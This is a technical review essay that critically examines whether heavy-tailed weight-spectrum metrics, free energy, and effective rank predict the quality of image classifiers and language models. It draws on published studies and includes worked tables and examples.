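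For each model, Yang and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between each metric and BLEU over the 20 passes of training. A chart in the conference version of the study, *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap*, ranks all 28 metrics by this correlation. The exponential decay rate came first, and the decay rate of the truncated power law came second. Plain alpha came eighth, alpha-hat eleventh and the spectral norm last.

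BLEU mostly rises as a model trains, so any quantity that falls steadily during training correlates almost perfectly with it, including the number of training passes left. Overfitting is a harder test, so the team compared runs with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to discourage memorization. They report that the decay rate of the truncated power law followed BLEU in both cases and distinguished the underfitted models from the overfitted ones, which a count of passes could not do.

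Yang and colleagues classify both decay rates as shape metrics, but they also depend on scale. Doubling every weight divides b by four but leaves alpha unchanged. The norms mostly rose along with BLEU in these runs, so a falling decay rate may partly show that the weights were growing. Weight growth can't explain the whole result, because three metrics that don't depend on scale ranked above the norms. The fit distance for the truncated power law came third, and stable rank came seventh, just ahead of alpha.

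For someone choosing training settings, the most useful test varied one setting and held the others fixed. Shape metrics did well when only the learning rate changed, and several had rank correlations close to 1 when only the amount of data changed. Most also worked when only the width changed, but stable rank did not, because wider matrices tend to have a higher stable rank whatever the model's quality. Depth hardly affected BLEU, so the team set it aside. The norm-based metrics did much better on the amount of data once the team divided them by the square root of the number of training examples, as the mathematical bounds behind those metrics require. The division also adds information about quality to the metrics, because models trained on more data were better.

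### Ranking the gap does not rank quality

Scale metrics tracked BLEU poorly but tracked the generalization gap well. Yang and colleagues defined this gap as BLEU on the training data minus BLEU on the test data. Of 28 metrics, the spectral norm ranked last for tracking BLEU and third for tracking the gap, while the exponential decay rate ranked first for BLEU and last for the gap. Much of the earlier research on generalization judged metrics by the gap, which can mislead because a metric that tracks the gap well may track BLEU poorly.

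Suppose a metric ranks gaps perfectly, and a user has to choose between two models.

| | Training error | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20 points | 25% |
| Model B | 30% | 5 points | 35% |

The metric ranks B above A because B has the smaller gap, but A makes fewer mistakes on new data. Knowing the training errors as well would not be enough to identify the better model. If A's gap were 40 points, its test error would be 45% and B would be better, even though the training errors and the order of the gaps would be the same.

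The distinction between test error and the gap matters less for many image classifiers, because they can learn their training examples almost perfectly. If training error is zero, the gap equals the test error. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, chose such models for a contest on predicting generalization, training them to nearly 100% accuracy on the training set. Translation models usually stay far from perfect training accuracy. They improve on both the training text and new text as they train, but the gap can still widen.

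Yang and colleagues reject simply reversing the sign of a norm that reliably rises with BLEU, because the correlation runs in the other direction in some studies of image classifiers. They argue that a theory is incomplete if a quantity that should rise with quality sometimes falls, however strong the correlation is. This standard is reasonable, and it also applies to alpha, whose correlation with quality changes direction in some collections of models.

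The comparison was not entirely fair to some of the metrics that use data. Several of them rely on the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, and the theory behind them requires it to be positive. The team used the tenth percentile of the margins, which stayed negative throughout training in translation because there are so many possible next tokens. The poor results of these metrics are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform where their assumptions hold.

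### The 51 pretrained models

The team then applied the metrics to 51 published language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They checked whether the larger or deeper models in a family had lower metric values, although this is often presented as a test of whether spectra can select good pretrained models. They did not rank the models by measured loss or benchmark scores. Size is a plausible stand-in for quality, since larger models in a family are usually better. But a parameter count, which requires no spectrum, would have scored perfectly on this test.

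Even so, no metric showed a strong rank correlation. Shape metrics generally did better than norms, and the mixed metrics, including alpha-hat, came in between. Each family had only three to five models, so random guessing would pick the largest one about 27% of the time on average and would order a family of three correctly one time in six.

The order of the metrics changed too. The exponential decay rate, which had tracked BLEU best, fell to sixth of the twelve metrics tested. The best metric was the fit distance of an ordinary power law, which had come tenth on translation. Yang and colleagues suggest that power laws fit these models better because their developers probably trained them for longer and on more data. If so, a user has to know how a model was trained before choosing a metric.

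A separate series of 24 small BERT models gave a clearer picture because the models form a grid of four widths and six depths. The fit distance of the truncated power law improved with both width and depth. The decay rate of the same curve improved with width but got worse with depth, so choosing an architecture by decay rate would have favored fewer layers.

### Simpson's paradox

Such reversals are often examples of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Take six invented models, three shallow and three deep, with the following average alphas and accuracies:

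| Model | Alpha | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Shallow 2 | 2.5 | 82% |
| Shallow 3 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Deep 1 | 4.0 | 94% |
| Deep 2 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Deep 3 | 5.0 | 90% |

Within each depth, lower alpha always goes with higher accuracy, so the rank correlation (rho) is −1, as the theory predicts. When all six models are combined, the squared differences in rank add up to 16 and rho is 1 − 96/210, or about +0.54, so higher alpha now tends to go with higher accuracy. Picking the model with the lowest alpha would give 84% accuracy, ten points below the best model.

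Both correlations are valid, but they answer different questions. The correlation within a depth applies when tuning the training of a chosen architecture, and the combined correlation when choosing between architectures. In this example, alpha would help with tuning but mislead someone comparing architectures.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they included translation models trained with very high learning rates, 1.5 and 2.0 times the standard schedule. Within groups of models, lower values of the shape metrics had gone with higher BLEU. Adding the high-rate models could reverse the overall trend because they had low BLEU scores and strongly influenced the fitted line. The team attributes the reversal to poor training and says that analysts often have to keep such models from biasing the results. But setting the learning rate too high is a common mistake, and a quality metric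 ought to detect it.

### The 2020 contest

The paradox appears even more clearly in Martin and Mahoney's *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021). They analyzed about 150 image classifiers that Jiang and colleagues had released for the contest. The Task 1 networks were trained on small photographs of everyday objects, and the Task 2 networks on photographs of house numbers. Each task has subgroups of networks with the same depth but different batch sizes, dropout and weight decay.

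Jiang and colleagues had tried to guard against metrics that only detect an obvious difference such as depth. Their score measured how much a metric's ranking of two models helps predict which has the larger generalization gap when some of the training settings are already known. They computed the score for different sets of known settings and kept the lowest value. However, the score ignores direction, so a metric that always picks the wrong model scores as well as one that always picks the right one. Martin and Mahoney instead looked at the direction of the trend in each subgroup.

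Within the subgroups, alpha fell as test accuracy rose, as their theory predicts. The spectral norm tended to rise with accuracy, although the mathematical bounds that motivate its use suggest that smaller norms are better. When they combined the subgroups in Task 2, both trends reversed, so better models had higher alphas and lower spectral norms. In Task 1, neither trend reversed when the subgroups were combined.

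The table gives the averages over subgroups. A negative tau means that lower values of the metric went with higher accuracy.

| Metric | Task 1: R² | Task 1: tau | Task 2: R² | Task 2: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| Alpha-hat | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Power-law fit distance | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

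This is good evidence that alpha carries some information about the effect of training settings when depth stays the same. Its correlation had the right sign in all ten subgroups, although tau was only −0.10 in one of them. Martin and Mahoney excluded layers with a fitted alpha of 8 or more from the average, reasoning that the fit was probably poor or the layer was close to random. The spectral norm had a more consistent ordering in Task 1, but with the opposite sign to what the bounds suggest.

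They conclude that scale metrics capture large architectural changes and shape metrics capture finer changes in training, so combining the two should handle both. Alpha-hat combines them, and the paradox in Task 2 disappears when they use it. They suggest that this explains alpha-hat's success in the earlier survey.

The Task 1 results are a problem for this explanation. Alpha-hat had almost no relation to accuracy in five of the six subgroups, with an R² of 0.04 or less. In the sixth it had a tau of 0.70, meaning that better networks tended to have worse scores. The likely reason is that alpha fell as accuracy rose while the largest eigenvalue grew, so the two parts of alpha-hat largely cancelled. Combining shape and scale corrected the comparison across depths in the other task, but in Task 1 it removed most of the information that alpha had provided within depths.

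### Whether the theory covers only well-trained models

Proponents of the theory reply to many of these failures by saying that it only covers well-trained models. Yang and colleagues say that the theory aims to make predictions about state-of-the-art models, and that anyone can produce a wrong correlation by training some of the models badly. This is a legitimate defense, since most theories apply only under certain conditions. But if a metric is supposed to replace test data, users need a way to check those conditions without test data.

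In the translation study, the team used BLEU scores to identify the best-tuned models. That is fine for testing the theory, but a user who already has BLEU scores does not need alpha. Martin and Mahoney also used test data to judge how well models were trained. They described many of the contest networks as overtrained because test accuracy in those groups fell as training accuracy rose.

The paper's labels also don't match the results very well. In the main discussion of Task 2, one subgroup is described as overtrained and a second as overtrained to a lesser extent. Alpha did best in these two, with taus of −0.87 and −0.74. A different subgroup is described as overtrained in a footnote, and alpha did worst there, with a tau of −0.25. If alpha can do well or badly in overtrained groups, a user can't rely on the label to decide when to trust the metric.

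An alpha between 2 and 6, the range Martin and Hinrichs favor for well-trained layers, does not guarantee that a layer is well trained. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) generated 10,000 untrained 512 by 512 layers and found that a small but noticeable share already had an alpha in that range.

They also trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and then altered one layer at a time. Replacing any layer with random numbers cut accuracy by about 87 points, to roughly chance, yet a noticeable share of these networks still had an alpha of around 5 in the altered layer. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its values from before training lowered accuracy by less than two points but often moved alpha far outside the range. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, they randomized each layer ten times. The rank correlation between the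 layer's alpha and the model's performance was −0.04 for GPT-2 and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large.

Normal training does not randomize single layers, so these experiments don't show that alpha is useless for comparing ordinary models. Most of the untrained layers fell outside the range, which makes an alpha far above 6 a reasonable warning sign. But an alpha inside the range doesn't show that a layer is well trained, or even trained at all.

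Ordinary training can also produce models that all fall in the range and that alpha then ranks incorrectly. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models of five sizes. For each size, he compared the standard design, which uses LayerNorm to rescale the network's internal activations, with a variant called DyT, which instead passes them through a function with bounded output. With 118 million training tokens, the results were:

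| Parameters | Alpha, standard | Alpha, DyT | DyT's held-out loss, compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | 18.8% higher |
| 124 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | 12.8% higher |
| 354 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | 13.4% higher |
| 1.3 billion | 5.24 | 4.59 | 10.4% higher |
| 3.78 billion | 5.44 | 4.04 | 27.9% higher |

All ten models had an average alpha between 2 and 6. In every pair, the DyT model had the lower alpha, so the heavy-tail view predicts that it is better, but the standard model had the lower loss. The DyT models were also worse at predicting the last word of short stories. With only one million training tokens, DyT had the lower alpha at four sizes but the lower loss at only two. Over both amounts of data, the model with the lower alpha had the lower loss in three of ten pairs, and in one of those three the alphas differed by only 0.03.

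Verma's comparison changes one component of the architecture and keeps the training data the same, much as a researcher testing a new design would. Its main weakness is that the models were undertrained, with at most 1.84 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in a typical well-balanced run. The alphas also come from a single training run of each model. A supporter of the theory could fairly say that these models are outside its scope, but would have to judge that from the training records, because the average alphas look healthy. People who download a model often don't have those records, and researchers who do usually also have held-out text to test the model on.

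## A score computed from the last weight matrix

Martin and Mahoney found a pattern in trained weights and then looked for a theory to explain why it goes with accuracy. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the marginal likelihood, a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics, and shows that, under some strong assumptions, it can be calculated from a network's last weight matrix alone. The resulting score is the free energy, and a lower value should mean a better model. On published vision and language models, its rank correlations with accuracy are around −0.7. Mahoney is also on this team, so the newest statistical case for the heavy-tail view again comes from its proponents. The paper's title doesn't quite match its mathematics, though, because the free energy is lowest for spectra without a heavy tail.

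### From the whole network to its last layer

The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability that it would generate the observed data if its parameters were drawn at random from a prior, a distribution over the values considered plausible in advance. A very flexible model can generate many data sets, so it gives each a small probability, and a very rigid model may be unable to generate the observed data at all. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so it is high in both cases and lower for a model that is just flexible enough.

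Nobody can calculate this exactly for all the weights of a large network, so Wilson and colleagues split the network in two. The layers before the last one turn the n training examples into an n × d matrix of features Φ, with one row per example. The last layer multiplies Φ by a d × m weight matrix W, where m is the number of outputs. Training should bring the network's outputs, ΦW, close to the targets Y.

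Now treat the features as fixed and the last-layer weights as random, with a Gaussian prior. If the loss is squared error, the free energy has an exact formula. Apart from a constant, it is

(λ/2n) · Tr(YᵀK⁻¹Y) + (1/2n) · log det K, with K = ΦΦᵀ + νI

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The regularizer λ is larger when the prior is concentrated on smaller weights, and ν is proportional to the noise in the targets. The trace term measures fit and is small when the targets lie along directions in which the features vary strongly. The determinant term measures flexibility and is large when the same features could have produced many other sets of targets.

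This formula still needs the training data. To remove them, Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training targets exactly, so that ΦW = Y, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so, as measured by the Frobenius norm. Strong features then need only small weights to reach the targets, so the weights carry the information about the features. As the noise goes to zero, the trace term becomes Tr(WᵀW), and log det K becomes log det(YᵀY) − log det(WᵀW) plus terms that don't depend on the features. Models trained on the same data share the same Y, so that part cancels in a comparison. After a change of normalisation, what remains is

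F = (λ/2m) · Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and the log determinant is the sum of their logarithms, so the score depends only on the spectrum and λ. Weights that are too large or too small raise the free energy. With a single output and λ = 1, the first two terms come to 0.5 for an eigenvalue of 1, 1.31 for an eigenvalue of 4 and 0.82 for an eigenvalue of 0.25.

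Taking the noise to zero comes from earlier work on models that have more parameters than data points and fit the data exactly. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, used the marginal likelihood to compare such models, because classical criteria penalise every extra parameter and so fail on them. Their criterion needs the training data, which the new score replaces with the last-layer weights.

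The assumptions fit large image classifiers much better than language models. Large image classifiers can come close to fitting their training data, and Wilson and colleagues cite theoretical work in which classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss end up with weights of the required form. They acknowledge that language models often don't reach zero training loss. The formula also requires more features than outputs, but a language model has an output for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands and usually only a few thousand features. In that case WᵀW has eigenvalues of zero and the log determinant is infinite.

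For language models, Wilson and colleagues therefore use a "dual" form, which has the same formula with WWᵀ in place of WᵀW and d in place of m. It too assumes an exact fit, which is impossible if the targets are the usual vectors with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. When a text uses the whole vocabulary, such targets vary in about as many independent directions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, while ΦW can vary in at most d. The derivation also covers only models with equal d, but the tested language models differ in d. The free energy formula was therefore derived for a different setting, and the case for using it on language models rests on how well it works.

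Even where the assumptions hold, the marginal likelihood may be the wrong target. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that it measures how probable the training data were before training, whereas users care about predictions after training. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model gives each data point after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose model A gives four data points probabilities of 0.5 each, and model B, which starts badly but learns fast, gives them 0.05, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. A has the higher marginal likelihood (0.063 against 0.026), but B will probably predict a fifth point better. Lotfi and colleagues also found neural architectures for which marginal likelihood and generalization were negatively correlated.

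*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood, arguing that a high value guarantees good predictions on new data if one also performs Bayesian inference correctly. It describes the debate as "far from concluded". The guarantee is of limited use here because ordinary training produces one set of weights instead of a distribution over them.

### Which spectra score well

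To use the formula, an analyst has to choose λ. The usual Bayesian choice is the value that minimises the free energy, which is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue. Substituting it gives

F = (1 + log 2π)/2 + ½ log(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. The constant is 1.42. The two means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal, and otherwise A is larger, so a flat spectrum has the lowest possible score. The table shows how the score changes as a four-eigenvalue spectrum becomes less even.

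| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 1.79 |
| 4, 1, 0.5, 0.005 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 2.15 |

Doubling the largest eigenvalue makes the upper tail heavier and raises the score from 1.62 to 1.79, where higher is worse. Shrinking the smallest eigenvalue a hundredfold raises it more, to 2.15. Alpha does not depend on the smallest eigenvalues, because analysts fit it only to the largest ones.

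There is independent evidence that the small end of the spectrum matters in language models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which is a language model's last weight matrix, in ten models. Altering a model's final internal state along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least changed the predictions, on average, several times as much as random alterations of the same length. Those directions carry much of the difference between the model's top few candidates for the next token. A score sensitive to small eigenvalues could therefore plausibly pick up something useful, but Xu compared directions within a model and did not test whether better models have larger small eigenvalues.

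When λ is at its best value, multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes A and G equally, so the score stays the same. The free energy in this form is therefore a pure shape metric, and a theorem by Mason-Williams and colleagues does not apply to it. They show that multiplying one layer of a simple network by a constant and dividing the next layer by the same constant can make the norms, alpha-hat and the alpha-norm arbitrarily large or small without changing any output.

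Rescaling a single column of the unembedding matrix does change the free energy. Common language models multiply each coordinate of the internal state by a learned weight before the unembedding matrix, and only the product of the weights and the matrix affects the predictions. Suppose the matrix has two perpendicular columns of length 1. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and its free energy is 1.42. Dividing the first column by 10 and multiplying the matching weight by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 0.01 and 1 and the free energy rises to 2.23. Xu avoids this by multiplying the weights into the matrix before calculating its spectrum. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix also changes the spectrum but not the predictions, since it shifts every token's score equally. Models from one developer may not differ much in these ways, but a comparison across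 developers would be safer with Xu's version of the matrix.

### Heavy tails in the free energy

Wilson and colleagues connect the free energy with heavy tails using a model of spectra from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025), which generalises the Marchenko-Pastur law. In an ordinary random matrix, the joint probability of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, so two eigenvalues rarely lie very close together. This repulsion arises because the matrix's eigenvectors point in random directions, and it weakens when the matrix has structure that restricts them. Hodgkinson and colleagues represent this by raising each factor to the power κ/N, where N is the number of eigenvalues. A very large κ gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, and a κ near zero gives a heavy tail. They call this family the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur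 distribution.

For a symmetric matrix with 1,000 rows, divided into 10-by-10 blocks, Hodgkinson and colleagues estimate that κ is 1,000 if the matrix has no special structure, about 9 if only the blocks along the diagonal are nonzero, and 0 if the matrix is diagonal. Structure can therefore produce a heavy tail even when no individual entry is extreme. This improves on the older comparison with matrices full of extreme entries, which trained weights don't resemble. When Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a small image classifier with different batch sizes, the values of κ fitted to its spectra ranged from infinity down to 0.001.

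For weight matrices, the density in this model behaves at large x like a power of x multiplied by e^(−βx), so the tail eventually falls off exponentially rather than as a pure power law. This resembles the truncated power law that did well on the translation models. But a "heavy tail" in this theory is not the same as a low alpha.

Hodgkinson and colleagues read a smaller κ as a sign of stronger built-in bias, which fits the conjecture that heavier tails go with better generalization. They add that it is "premature" to link κ precisely to generalization. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, prove that for a spectrum of the right overall scale, the free energy always falls as κ rises, so lighter tails are better. Their formula gives the following values for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, with λ at its best value and a spectrum that starts at zero. The spread is the variance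 of the eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean.

| Spectrum | Spread | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 2 | 0.50 | 1.563 |
| κ = 4 | 0.375 | 1.524 |
| κ = 20 | 0.275 | 1.495 |
| Marchenko-Pastur (infinite κ) | 0.25 | 1.487 |
| Flat | 0 | 1.419 |

Within this family, the Marchenko-Pastur law has the lowest free energy, and it is the spectrum usually associated with a network that has learned nothing. Wilson and colleagues note this in the appendix and respond that the free energy applies only to networks that fit their training data, which random weights generally don't. Among networks that do fit, the score is lowest for the one whose spectrum is closest to random, so any departure from randomness beyond what fitting requires counts against a network. This view is coherent, but it is very different from the claim that a heavier tail indicates a better model.

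The language-model results agree with the theorem. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text and released them with many intermediate checkpoints. In these models, κ rose during training while the loss fell. The eigenvalues became less spread out relative to their mean as the models improved.

Wilson and colleagues also define a parameter called "heaviness", h = κ/β, and find that an optimal heaviness exists. The name is misleading because, in the high-temperature model, h equals the mean eigenvalue multiplied by twice the matrix's aspect ratio (columns divided by rows). For a matrix of fixed size, it therefore measures the same thing as the Frobenius norm. They do call it "scale-based", and they derive its relation to the mean eigenvalue in their appendix. Their optimal heaviness is the one at which the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ, so it describes the size of the weights, not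 the shape of the tail.

### Following a network through training

Wilson and colleagues also tracked the free energy during training. They trained ResNet50, an image classifier, for 200 passes through each of two small photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used the released checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. They report that free energy and test loss had correlations of 0.927 and 0.984 for the vision runs, and 0.986 and 0.965 for the language models. These are much stronger than the correlations of around −0.7 for published models. However, checkpoints from one run share a trend over time, which can inflate the correlations measured during training.

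The vision results have a more serious problem, which is how Wilson and colleagues chose λ. They kept it constant through each run and set it to 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. This uses test data. It also shapes the result. Let r be the mean eigenvalue at some epoch divided by the mean eigenvalue at the best epoch. The free energy then becomes

F = ½ log 2π + ½(r − log r) + ½ log(A/G)

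The middle term is smallest when r = 1, which is true at the best epoch by construction. The term is 0.15 higher when the mean eigenvalue is twice its value at that epoch, and 0.10 higher when it is half that value. In these runs the mean eigenvalue fell steadily, so the term falls until the best epoch and rises afterwards, as does test loss in a network that eventually overfits. The two would therefore correlate even if the shape of the spectrum contained no information about quality.

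The same choice explains why they find that test error is lowest when h reaches its theoretical optimum. The optimum is where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ, and they had set 1/λ to the mean eigenvalue at the epoch of lowest test error. They conclude from the agreement that h measures how far a network underfits or overfits, but the agreement follows from how they set 1/λ, apart from small errors in fitting the distribution.

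Wilson and colleagues report that when they recalculated λ at every epoch, which removes the middle term and needs no test data, the correlation for the vision networks became very poor. They leave finding the right λ in advance to future work. Until someone does, developers can't use the free energy to decide when to stop training an image classifier.

Both ways of choosing λ worked for the language models. The shape of the spectrum seems to change with the loss without any use of the test set, which is better evidence for the theory than anything in the vision runs.

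Wilson and colleagues also applied the score to earlier layers, which they motivate but do not derive. In ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, every layer had a correlation above 0.9, but λ was again taken from the best epoch. The Pythia results were more mixed. The matrices labelled "Dense" did well at nearly all depths and sizes. The query-key matrices, which help decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, did well in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Pythia-12B, most of them had a strong correlation in the wrong direction, so a better checkpoint usually had a worse score. They advise some care in choosing which matrices to use, but a user without test data could not know which layers to trust.

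One experiment shows that free energy is limited as an absolute measure of quality. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet18, a smaller version of the same classifier, on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, so the best possible accuracy on new images was 10%, the same as guessing. Once the network had memorized its training set, free energy still tracked test loss, with a correlation of 0.819, but its value did not separate the trained networks from untrained ones. The checkpoint with the lowest free energy may therefore be the best in its run and still classify new images no better than guessing.

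### Tests on published models

The comparisons between finished models are fairer, because Wilson and colleagues set λ for each model from its own weights and used no test data to compute the score. For pretrained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a public software library, they compared the free energy of the last layer with top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The rank correlation was −0.71 across eight architecture types and −0.8 or stronger within most of them, but it had the wrong sign for ResNeXt (0.50).

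For language models they used the dual form.

| Models | Number | Sizes | Benchmark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 | 410 million to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 2 billion to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | −0.77 |

With six models in each family, a random ordering would do at least this well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5, though Wilson and colleagues call the result strong evidence. Model size orders the models better. In *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, LAMBADA accuracy at a late checkpoint rises with every increase in size, from 43.3% for the 410-million-parameter model to 65.0% for the largest, so parameter count would have ordered the six models perfectly. The scores of the three largest Qwen3.5 models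 also rise with size, from 85.3% to 86.7% to 87.8%. The first two scores come from Qwen's model card and the third from Alibaba Cloud's announcement.

The −0.71 correlation for vision models excludes two groups on which the score failed. The first is networks that apply dropout just before the last layer, such as VGG and EfficientNet. Their combined correlation was 0.00, and VGG alone had +0.81, which is the wrong sign. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, or that it breaks the split between features and weights. The second group is vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their combined correlation was 0.14, although one family, Swin, had −0.83 on its own. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the split into features and a last layer may be too crude for these models, though they apply the same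 split to language transformers.

These explanations may be right, and a user can easily check a model's code for dropout. But Wilson and colleagues offer them as guesses about failures they had already seen. They didn't test the guesses by, for example, training the same network with and without dropout. Someone with a new architecture can't tell in advance whether it belongs with the ResNets or with the vision transformers.

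Wilson and colleagues also retested the metrics of Martin and colleagues. They ran the same version of the WeightWatcher software on the old checkpoints from the 2021 survey and on current torchvision models. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with top-5 accuracy, with all the models in a group pooled. A useful metric would have a strongly negative correlation.

| Metric | 2021 checkpoints | Current models | Current, with dropout | Vision transformers |
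|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Spectral norm | −0.89 | 0.35 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Alpha-hat | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Alpha-norm | −0.87 | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Alpha | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |

On the old checkpoints (ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models), the norms and alpha-hat did as well as the survey had claimed. On current models without dropout or a transformer design, the sign reversed, and models with larger norms and a higher alpha-hat tended to be more accurate. Alpha, the metric closest to the original theory, had the wrong sign in both groups. The free energy did badly on the old checkpoints because of VGG. No metric had the right sign in all four groups.

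The ResNets are the most informative case because the architecture is the same in both tests and only the trained weights differ. On the old weights, the Frobenius norm and alpha-hat both had a correlation of −1.00 with accuracy. On the current weights, their correlations were 0.50 and −0.20, while the free energy's correlation went from −0.90 to −1.00. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these networks so heavily for performance that the weights are over-regularized. If so, the earlier success of the norms and alpha-hat depended on how developers trained networks at the time, and the free energy's success on today's weights may not last either.

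## The view that spectra record training choices, not performance

Alpha-hat's failure on the retrained ResNets suggests that a spectrum may mainly reflect how a model was trained. Testing this requires models whose training settings vary by design. Kulkarni and colleagues built a set of 108 such models, all small language models, and concluded that the spectrum of the unembedding matrix reflects training settings more than performance.

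The main metric is effective rank, given below as a percentage of its maximum. Earlier studies had linked low effective rank to poor performance, but they relied on one family of models.

### Effective rank and loss in 108 models

The models have 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 or 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. All have six layers, and their internal states have between 64 and 768 dimensions. The team trained them on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. The default run at each size used 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 text sequences, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate set by a published rule. The team then varied batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and number of tokens, each in a separate series. All five series include the default, so the 18 variants at each size cover 14 distinct configurations.

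The team measured each model's loss on the Pile and on computer code from another collection, before and after quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. They also fine-tuned each model on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. They then measured its loss on the new material, and on the Pile to see how much it had forgotten.

The table gives the rank correlation between effective rank and each loss. A negative value means higher effective rank went with lower loss.

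| Loss measured | Unadjusted | Adjusted for size and tokens | Adjusted for all settings | Added R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| Code, no fine-tuning | −0.67 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.004 |
| The Pile, quantized | −0.69 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.006 |
| Code, quantized | −0.66 | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.018 |
| Python, fine-tuned | −0.63 | 0.04 | not given | −0.003 |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | −0.64 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.002 |
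| The Pile, after Python | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.001 |
| The Pile, after mathematics | −0.63 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.000 |

The fourth column gives the partial correlation between effective rank and loss, controlling for model size and training settings. The last column gives the share of variation in loss among held-out models that effective rank explains beyond size, compute and token count. It is negative when adding effective rank makes the predictions worse.

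Much of the strength of the unadjusted correlations comes from model size. In one comparison, the 4-million-parameter model had an effective rank of 49% and a loss of 6.68, while the 75-million-parameter model had 85% and 4.62. After the team adjusted for all the settings, the correlation was statistically significant only for the two quantized losses, and effective rank never explained more than an extra 1.8% of the variation.

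The team also adjusted for size and tokens using a standard scaling law, which left the correlation with loss on the Pile at −0.72. They take that as a sign that effective rank captures something beyond size and tokens. But the linear adjustment for the same two quantities cut the correlation to −0.21, so the scaling law probably fitted these models badly and left much of the effect of size in place. The appendix gives two values for the partial correlation on the Pile, −0.13 in one table and −0.26 in another, without explaining the difference. A value of −0.26 would be statistically significant, though still far weaker than −0.70.

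Effective rank is only loosely related to loss across individual models. It ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5. The worst models had learning rates around 0.01 that stayed relatively high until the end of training, and they did not have the lowest effective rank.

Effective rank was most useful for predicting loss after quantization. For the smallest models, this loss rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Some of the 4-million-parameter models with low weight decay had a good loss despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse when they were quantized. A very concentrated spectrum may therefore be a sign that a small model will perform badly after compression, even if its ordinary loss is good. The relation was inconsistent among the 75-million-parameter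 models.

Forgetting showed no such pattern. After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on the Pile whatever their effective rank had been. Models with low weight decay, which had the most concentrated spectra, tended to keep the lowest loss.

### Where effective rank keeps some predictive value

Kulkarni and colleagues also calculated the correlation with loss on the Pile separately for each size.

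| Parameters | Unadjusted | Adjusted for settings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −0.659 | 0.024 |
| 8 million | −0.695 | −0.046 |
| 16 million | −0.657 | −0.244 |
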